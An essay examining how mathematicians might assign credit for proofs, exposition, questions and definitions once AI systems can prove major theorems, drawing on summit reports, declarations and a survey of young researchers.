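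Some mathematicians think that AI changes only the order of events, so that understanding comes after a proof instead of before it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that Scott Armstrong, like Gowers, expects people to need some weeks to understand the Navier–Stokes proof. But the old rules rewarded finding a proof and understanding it together. Someone who now spends months understanding a finished proof gets no credit for finding it, which is a reason to shift some credit from finding proofs to understanding them.

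The argument does not establish where credit should go, or even that theorems must lose it. A committee could ask authors to explain their proofs at a blackboard and otherwise carry on as before. But leaving the rules alone has its own drawback, which Auffinger (2026) describes in *Open problems, open mathematics*. Mathematicians used to share half-finished ideas freely, perhaps because turning an outline into a proof took so much work. Auffinger has now seen trainees rush papers online for fear that others could quickly carry out strategies the trainees had already described. He has started telling his own students to be careful about what they share.

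Auffinger suggests learning from biology, where researchers also had reasons to keep data to themselves. During the Human Genome Project, the Bermuda Principles called for rapid public release of DNA sequences, and the later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to ensure that the people who produced the data got proper recognition. He doesn't know what the equivalent for mathematics would be. When 32 mathematicians met at Harvard in October, one of their five working groups discussed how to evaluate research, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026).

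Two days after OpenAI's October release, Proofs and Prompts began publishing short reactions from mathematicians. Tim Santens had thought of the theorem about the zero-free strip as science fiction, and he expects mathematical research to change massively. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field on the list. He noticed some people still insisting that the solved problems in their fields were not so important, a stage he had already passed. Henry Bradford mostly felt disoriented, and worried that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

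### A solved problem keeps its worth

Scott Aaronson described the day of the October release as one of the biggest in mathematical history, even though he had personal reasons to resent it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her, and OpenAI's model proved it first. Aaronson listed about a dozen results and thought any of them could have been the result of the year in some area. One is a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about $n^{2.25}$ steps. The previous best method took about $n^{2.37}$ steps, and the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$.

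Aaronson holds that anyone may solve a mathematical problem, even a company that mathematicians hate. He thinks that people who want AI users to leave open problems alone are defending mathematicians' careers and have not shown that the public would benefit. He also argues that nobody could enforce such a rule, because anyone with a subscription will soon have similar tools. He was replying partly to the Association for Human Mathematics, which wrote in its *Statements* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson imagined Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who surprised Hardy with pages of new identities.

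Others have reached similar conclusions. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he fears for his job. But he thinks mathematicians should protect the human ability to understand and explore mathematics rather than preserve unsolved problems to keep a familiar way of working. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind appeals to Platonism, the view that mathematical truths exist whether or not anyone knows them. If discovering those truths is valuable in itself, Platonists should welcome a machine that discovers more of them.

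An answer may not be much use, though, if nobody can read its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) asks what good it does to know that such a proof exists. It adds that mathematicians rarely go back and delete the "if" from theorems that assume a conjecture, since those theorems are valid either way. This argument understates the value of answering a famous question. Mathematicians had long known that Chebyshev's conjecture about primes was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one Dirichlet *L*-function, but they did not know whether either was true until November.

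The objection is stronger for minor problems, on which little else depends. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* warns of a flood of papers that are correct and new but contribute to no larger story and give neither authors nor readers any intuition. Aaronson's principle does not prevent this, because a problem hardly worth solving does not become more valuable when a machine solves it.

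Henry Wilton raised a different objection in his reaction to the October release. He cares a lot about more than a dozen of the problems OpenAI solved, but he regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries to give their work structure and long-term goals. Solving a problem has always used it up, but mathematicians usually had years to find the next one, and they cannot replace hundreds overnight.

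### Reward whoever makes the result understandable

Bessis begins his essay with Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. He distinguishes "official math", the derivation of theorems from axioms by steps that are either valid or invalid, from "secret math", the intuition and mental techniques that let people do it. Yet under their code of honour, he writes, mathematicians get no points for definitions and negative points for exposition, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. The essay's subtitle is "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". A machine that produces official math can ruin a profession that gives credit for nothing else, even if it leaves most of what mathematicians do untouched.

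The earlier Lean proof that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even shows the difference on a small scale. It used induction, two automatic procedures and a line of algebra. A person might say that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so their product is too. Both arguments prove the theorem, but only the second suggests how to extend it. One of any three neighbouring numbers is a multiple of 3, and at least one is even, so their product is always a multiple of 6, as in 4 × 5 × 6 = 120.

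Research papers have the same problem on a much larger scale. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's Unique Games paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though some results seemed to rule this out. When she asked Astra what one component of the proof achieved, it had to combine statements from all over the paper to answer. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural construction. If she or someone else finds one, the theorem will be the same, but many more people will be able to use its ideas.

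Understanding is hard to measure in practice. Referees have no agreed test for it as they do for proofs, so rewarding clarity could end up rewarding charm or good connections. As a partial remedy, Lehalle would have authors break a proof into pieces and record which assumptions each piece needs. Some pieces show where the theorem could be strengthened, and others can be carried over to different theories. Referees could check much of this, but they still wouldn't know whether readers come to understand the proof.

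AI can also write explanations. Three AI systems helped Rubinstein with his guide to the Riemann proof, and Moshkovitz was already using Astra to read a proof that another model had written. If clear exposition becomes as easy to produce as proof, paying people for it will run into the same trouble. The best reply is to reward what a person has learned, since a text explains nothing until somebody understands it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* describes what understanding involves: knowing why the statement is natural, which ideas make the proof work, how the result fits the surrounding theory and what new questions it raises. A committee can judge these much more easily in a conversation than from a list of publications.

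### Discount what a public model can do

After his experiment, Gowers wrote that contributing to mathematics would now require proving something that language models can't. It used to be enough to prove something new that at least somebody found interesting.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Credit goes to what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or organising a theory. Suppose an author notices an unexpected symmetry, and a model can derive the other 30 pages of the paper once it is given the symmetry. Under Guo's rule, the author gets credit for the symmetry but not for those pages. Mathematicians already treat arithmetic this way, since multiplying large numbers by hand does not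 earn anyone a doctorate. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* predicts that work which machines can easily do will eventually lose its value.

The rule needs someone to decide what a model can easily do, and the answer depends on how many times they try. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of four attempts when Epoch AI tested it on the conjecture of Brian and Larson. If its true chance of success is 25% per attempt, a referee who tries once will probably conclude that the result is beyond the model. One who tries four times has a 68% chance of seeing it succeed, and one who tries ten times has a 94% chance. The referee also starts with the finished theorem, while the author had to work out what to prove. An AI company running the tests would have a commercial interest in showing that its model could reproduce as much as possible.

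The date of the work matters too. A student who starts a three-year project in 2026 may find that a model released in 2028 can do all of it in an afternoon. Judging the project against the newest model would give the student no credit for three years of work. It would be fairer to judge it against the tools available when the student did the work, but this means keeping old models running or relying on records of what they could do.

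Even then, not everyone has the same tools. Wu had tried many times with ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group *F*, a famous object in his field, has a property called amenability. OpenAI's model proved that it does not. Wu guessed that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing power. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician working in Austria, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026) that she has no professional AI account. She thinks every paper should disclose the resources its author had, and she starts by disclosing her own, a temporary position and a competitive scholarship. The *Notes* also ask mathematicians to respect and protect colleagues who prefer not to use AI, because mathematics may need them later.

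*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* raises another problem with discounts. If people expect less credit for results obtained with a lot of help from AI, they may hide the help, especially when they are looking for a job. Guo's rule reduces the incentive to hide it, because the rule subtracts what a tool could have done whether or not the author used one. But this also makes the rule harsh, since a mathematician who spends a month proving a lemma by hand, and learns a great deal from it, gets no more credit for the lemma than someone who typed a prompt.

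Discounting results that a model could produce would hurt beginners most. Gowers points out that supervisors used to start doctoral students on fairly gentle problems, which models can now solve. The discount may be reasonable when measuring what someone has added to mathematics, but it is a poor way to judge whether a student is learning to do research.

### Reward questions, definitions and theories

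Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the collected reactions, felt sad that solving problems might no longer distinguish mathematicians from other people. But he pointed out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. If AI can answer almost any precise question, choosing the question should earn more of the credit.

Definitions can matter just as much. Mathematicians exclude 1 from the primes, for example, so that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. If 1 counted as a prime, 6 would be 2 × 3, but also 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3. Lean works equally well with either definition, so someone has to decide which is more useful. Bessis's two favourite definitions were similarly useful in his field. The preprint in which he introduced them left out hundreds of pages of routine detail, but other people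 adopted the language and filled in much of the missing material in a 700-page book.

Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas. This is attractive as long as the ideas still have to come from people, but Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, doubts that they will have to. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

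There are already signs that AI can contribute new questions and ideas. Deep Think suggested a generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 that mathematicians turned into a paper, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea in the Riemann proof. Moshkovitz says that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new code, which she compared to something made by aliens. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) considers what would happen if someone trained an algorithm to recognise important questions. The algorithm could mass-produce such questions and pass them to other systems to solve. Even if those systems solved only a small percentage, they would produce a stream of papers.

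Roman Sauer wants to expand the idea of what a mathematician is and does. He thinks mathematicians should not retreat to whatever qualities they currently regard as human, because this would leave them with a smaller and smaller role.

Good questions deserve credit because they lead to good mathematics, as Weil's conjectures did, and that holds whether or not AI can produce them. But if AI produces equally good ones, rewarding them will no longer guarantee mathematicians a role. Anyone with a model could also easily abuse such rewards by publishing thousands of conjectures and waiting for one to become famous, so credit would have to depend on what other people later do with a question.

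People may still help decide which questions are good. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) imagines mathematicians giving AI systems continuous feedback about what is interesting, while the systems' results change what mathematicians find interesting next. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that researchers could instead choose questions because they suit automated methods, rather than because experts think they matter.

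### Mathematics as something people do

The Leiden Declaration grew out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands in September 2025. A smaller group published it on June 2, 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The signatories want credit and responsibility for mathematics to stay with people, though they do not reject AI. They value mathematics partly because it produces understanding, clarity and judgement in the communities that do it. Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

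The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced itself in September, goes further. Its members promise not to work for AI companies and not to publish mathematical text generated by AI. They can also join an "AI-free caucus", whose members find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting any AI tool. The association's *Members* page lists 808 people, 532 of them in the caucus. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that these figures had risen to 1,008 and 654 by October 21.

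The Association for Human Mathematics argues that mathematical progress requires expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully. It warns that if they let machines write and think for them, they will lose the expertise and eventually the progress. On this view, mathematics advances only when people come to know more, so the Association did not need to find a mistake in the proofs before rejecting OpenAI's claim that the October release advanced mathematics.

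*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* makes the most uncompromising version of the case. It treats mathematics as a group activity in which deeper understanding of old ideas leads to new ones. On this view, a sound AI proof would have no value unless it stimulated mathematicians as a colleague's work does. This seems too strong, because an engineer who needs to know the limits of an error-correcting code can rely on a verified theorem without being stimulated by its proof.

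Kirwin Hampshire, who calls himself an "embryonic" mathematician, finds the appeal to human practice evasive. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (2026), he argues that nobody will pay for the comforting future in which people still learn, teach and appreciate mathematics after machines become better at proving theorems. Universities do pay mathematicians to teach and go to conferences, but they expect good theorems in return. A few established people might keep their jobs, while newcomers like him would be left to do mathematics in the evenings.

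Hampshire's main concern, more than money, is losing the experience of discovery. He considers it close to a religious experience, and thinks that appreciating a machine's discoveries cannot replace it. He imagines telling a novelist that she may never write again, but that people will still value her opinions about other books. The Leiden Declaration strikes him as a muffled scream, because he thinks it leaves this loss unspoken. He may not be unusual, since Avigad (2026) writes in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that the people he talks to seem to worry more about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics than about losing their jobs.

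Hampshire's point about money has a partial answer. Auffinger's colleagues in biology bring him questions that require new mathematics, and they need people who can think abstractly about a phenomenon as well as prove theorems. Society may also want experts who can judge whether a machine has answered the right question. One mathematician quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* says there is an urgent need to explain the value of a large pool of human experts, even if finding new proofs is no longer part of their role.

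But these are reasons to pay mathematicians for being useful. They don't show that anyone will pay for mathematics because it is worth doing for its own sake, and they don't help someone who mainly wants to discover things. Members of the AI-free caucus can still work out a proof for themselves, but a machine might publish it first.

### One cheap proof under each standard

Suppose Maria publishes a minor conjecture. Years later Tom, who knows little about the field, pays $20 to have a public model prove it. Lean verifies the 40-page proof, but nobody reads it. Priya then works out why the conjecture is true and proves it in two clear pages.

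*Even more on AI and math* describes how an AI system solved one of the author's open problems with an extremely complicated proof. The author then found a much easier two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. The author could hold this whole proof in mind, but acknowledged that people usually remember their own proofs more easily than other people's.

| Standard | The model's 40 pages | Priya's two pages |
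|---|---|---|
| A solved problem keeps its worth | They settle the conjecture, so they count, but only as much as a minor conjecture can | They add little unless they prove something stronger |
| Reward understanding | They count for little until someone can explain them | They are the main contribution |
| Discount what a public model can do | Tom gets almost nothing | She gets credit for whatever a model could not have produced |
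| Reward questions and theories | Maria deserves more credit than Tom | They count if the idea leads to new questions or a useful definition |
| Mathematics as a human practice | They matter only if they stimulate people | They are mathematics in the full sense |

Most of these standards favour Priya over Tom, but for different reasons. Suppose Tom had typed one more prompt to ask for a shorter proof, and the model had returned the same two pages. Priya would then get almost no credit for the proof under Guo's rule, because a standard tool could reproduce it. Someone who agrees with Thurston could still give her credit for understanding the proof and teaching it to others.

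The standards also disagree if we replace Maria's minor conjecture with the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who thinks a solved problem keeps its worth would consider the unreadable proof an enormous contribution and a later explanation a welcome addition. Bessis might well admire the explanation more than the proof.

Part of this disagreement disappears once people specify what the credit is for. A mathematician who needs Maria's conjecture for her own work can use it as soon as she trusts the proof, and she has no reason to care that Tom paid only $20. The $20 matters a great deal to a committee choosing between Tom and Priya, because the committee wants to know what each of them can do.

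## What should a thesis, a paper or a job application now show?

Committees hiring mathematicians this winter must choose between people like Tom and Priya before anyone has agreed on a new standard. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann told a newspaper that until the end of August, appointments and promotions still depended mainly on who had proved a theorem first (DeepTech, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*, 2026). Two meetings at Harvard that autumn produced advice on what to look for instead.

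### Less weight on the first proof

The October meeting brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that the profession stop placing primary value on the first demonstration of a result, particularly if someone could get the argument from AI tools with relatively little work. They would give more credit for:

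- exposition that simplifies an argument or reveals new structure
- a readable version of a verified AI proof, if the result is significant
- new questions, conjectures and research directions
- formalisation, and work on open-source projects and other shared resources
- new ways of using AI in mathematics
- broad and deep knowledge of the subject

They also want committees to value the expertise people gain from independent proofs and meaningful partial progress, even when an AI system has produced overlapping work. They do not say how much each item should count.

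One of their smaller proposals is that a paper using a result should cite whichever references help the reader most. A clear account of someone else's theorem could then receive citations that now go to the first proof, and committees already look at citations.

For hiring and promotion, deep mathematical expertise would stay central, but departments would add the wider list of contributions to their scoring guides. Applicants might submit an explanatory video or a statement about how they communicate mathematics. The group also suggests that departments consider accepting research statements that omit future plans. This protects applicants from readers who could use AI to carry out those plans first, but it hides the best evidence that an applicant can choose good questions, a skill the group wants to reward. A committee could ask about plans in an interview instead.

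The group suggests that large teams follow the laboratory sciences by stating who did the investigation, the validation, the writing and so on. If a paper doesn't separate these roles clearly, its authors should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. They should do so even if the work has been checked in Lean or by another AI system.

### What a doctorate should train people to do

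The earlier meeting, on September 17 and 18, was about doctoral programmes. According to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026), its 24 participants included Larry Guth and Daniel Litt, and a panel of graduate students and postdocs contributed. The participants offered their recommendations as a starting point for each department to discuss changes to its own programme. One of the organisers, Melanie Matchett Wood, told The Harvard Crimson that mathematicians should use AI to increase human understanding and not let knowledge be stored only in machines (Tang and Zhao (2026), in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*).

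In advice on the summit's reading list, Pavel Etingof (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tells students to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. A student who does this can use a model heavily and still defend every line of a thesis. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that graduate programmes and hiring committees rely more on talks, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, so that they no longer judge people by papers alone.

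A group of symplectic geometers has also written guidelines, Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), which they present only as advice and accept may soon be out of date. They insist that mathematicians must remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting.

Students still need problems to learn on. One young mathematician suggests giving them good small projects even if ChatGPT could do the work. The mathematician's own first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed, and that student became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The suggestion works only if examiners give students some credit for work a model could have done, which Guo would not do when judging a paper.

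### Rules in force and proposals

Neither Harvard report is binding. Some rules are already in force, but they cover disclosure and responsibility rather than how much value a committee should give a theorem. In January 2023 the preprint server arXiv told authors to report significant use of AI text generators, in line with the standards of their field. It added that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however the text was produced. That same year, the Committee on Publication Ethics took the position that an AI tool cannot be an author.

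Mathematicians are still working out a standard for disclosing AI use. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new arXiv paper in two fields from September 14 to 18 for a statement about AI, and planned to write politely to some authors about their responsibility to report their methods. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to make detailed statements compulsory, and begins with one of its own. Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself.

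Other proposals would change what institutions reward. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) asks departments to rewrite their job advertisements in the current hiring season to name the activities they expect to stay valuable. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a Dutch draft written for a workshop on December 4, would keep people responsible for understanding a result and judging its value.

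In October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, the checking of AI-assisted results and the drafting of professional norms. DeepTech quotes a mathematician who objects that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of it will go to checking and learning tools rather than to jobs.

### What young mathematicians reported

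Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three MIT graduate students, thought the debate had left out the people with the most at stake. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, they collected anonymous answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, and most were in the United States. Almost all answered before OpenAI's release of October 6.

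Brandenberger and her colleagues write in their conclusion that 75.5% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. But DeepTech puts the share at nearly 70%. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

Many respondents were paying to keep up, and 62% of the 181 who said how they paid for an AI subscription used at least some of their own money. DeepTech reported that more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it.

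The survey also asked whether people would still want a mathematical career if "proof digestion" became the main creative task. Proof digestion covers everything between the formal check of a proof and the community's deep understanding of it, such as talks, survey articles and textbooks. More than half said no. Yet the most popular reasons for doing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, while solving problems came third. So respondents seem to value understanding without wanting to spend their careers explaining what a machine has found. Some also doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale.

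Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey was not a scientific study. People chose whether to answer, and those with the most to say may have been the most likely to respond. If people whose chances had fallen were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a figure of 70% among respondents would correspond to only about 44% of all young mathematicians. The timing could have the opposite effect, since the October release may have made people gloomier.

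Accounts from a volunteer survey are better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens. One respondent described a research group that had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. The group told a visiting student about the problem, and the student then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had been stuck for several weeks because an AI-generated paper relevant to a project was nearly unreadable, and none of its human authors could explain it much better. Several professors had asked a third respondent to check AI-generated proofs, and the respondent felt demoted from collaborator to checking machine.

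Not all respondents were unhappy: some learned faster with AI, and one was relieved that publishing might count for less. One respondent worried less about getting a permanent job than about the future of the field, and wondered what value they would bring to such a job in five or ten years. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous student gives a similar reason for leaving academia after the doctorate. The student says the profession is becoming unrecognisable, and that the decision has nothing to do with job security.

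### A theorem overtaken a month before the defence

Suppose Lena has spent three years proving a conjecture for her doctorate. A month before her defence, an AI company releases a proof of the same theorem, checked in Lean. Under the old standard, she needed a new theorem, and hers is no longer new. Her examiners would probably still pass her, because her draft is older than the release and mathematicians have long respected independent discovery. Journals and hiring committees have less reason to be generous, since they don't usually give credit twice for one result. Her job application is now much weaker, even though she knows as much as she did before the release.

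The Harvard proposals would help her, though how much depends on what is in the thesis:

| Lena's thesis contains | Old standard | Harvard proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A different proof that explains more | Some credit for a second proof | Credit for independent work and for exposition, and later papers should cite her if her version helps readers most |
| Essentially the same proof | Little credit beyond the degree | Credit for the expertise she gained |
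| A proof of an important special case | The release makes it obsolete | Credit for meaningful partial progress |

The proposals also lower the reward for being first. Lena would therefore lose less by coming second, but she might have gained less from her theorem even if the company had never tried the problem.

Lena's examiners have to establish that she found the proof herself. Dated drafts and her supervisor's testimony would help. Another student, Sam, might start from the company's proof and spend the month turning it into a clear chapter. If the theorem is significant, the Harvard group would call this an important contribution too. Both students might answer every question in an oral examination, which tests who understands an argument more reliably than who discovered it. The difference may not matter to a department that needs a good teacher, but it matters a great deal for a doctorate,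 which is supposed to show that someone can do original research.

Lena would not necessarily have been safer if she had chosen formalisation. Sidharth Hariharan based his master's thesis on a project to formalise sphere packing, and in February 2026 an AI system finished it before his group did. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* also mentions this episode. The group's careful work kept its value, but a committee would have to look closely to tell it from the AI's code.

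Established mathematicians have had the same experience as Lena. In *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*, Tsingos (2026) recalls the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamenting that the October release had solved every problem he was working on. Nobody will doubt his ability, because he proved it before AI could do such work. One respondent to the MIT survey asked how future committees would know that a young mathematician is clever if an AI system can replicate the papers.

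### Can committees carry this out?

Theorems are hard to compare, and a survey article, a Lean library and a set of conjectures are harder. Including all three in a scoring guide does not help until somebody decides how many points each is worth, which the Harvard group did not do. A department could make exposition easier to compare by asking every shortlisted candidate to explain the same paper, but this would favour candidates whose field is closest to the paper's.

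AI can also write most of the new documents. It can draft a communication statement or a video script as easily as a research statement, so these show little about the applicant unless someone asks questions afterwards. This is a good reason to hold the conversations that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend, although conversations are the most laborious kind of evidence to collect.

Suppose a post attracts 300 applicants. If each sends a 20-minute video, one committee member needs 100 hours to watch them all. Talking to 30 shortlisted applicants for an hour each takes only 30 hours, but the committee first has to reject the other 270. If it does so by counting papers, it is still using the old standard to choose whom to interview. It could partly avoid this by choosing some of the shortlist at random from all applicants with a solid letter of recommendation, though most departments would dislike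 having to defend that method.

Harvard CMSA acknowledges that many of its proposals may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. Faculty also referee papers, which AI has made much easier to write without making them easier to judge. Trombetti (2026) has built a public site, described in *ProofForum*, where mathematicians can examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results together. Such sites could spread the work of checking results among more people, but they depend on volunteers. The Harvard group's promise of credit for shared resources would give people a reason to volunteer if committees honored it.

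Students have to choose what to work on before they know how committees will judge it. A student who spends 2027 writing a clear account of the Unique Games proof will have fewer theorems to show than a classmate who spends the year prompting a model. One survey respondent who avoids AI already sees other students with more publications, and suspects that they do not disclose how much AI they use. If departments don't state their criteria, students are safest producing as many papers as possible. Harlev therefore wants committees to announce their criteria before applications arrive, without waiting for everyone else to agree.
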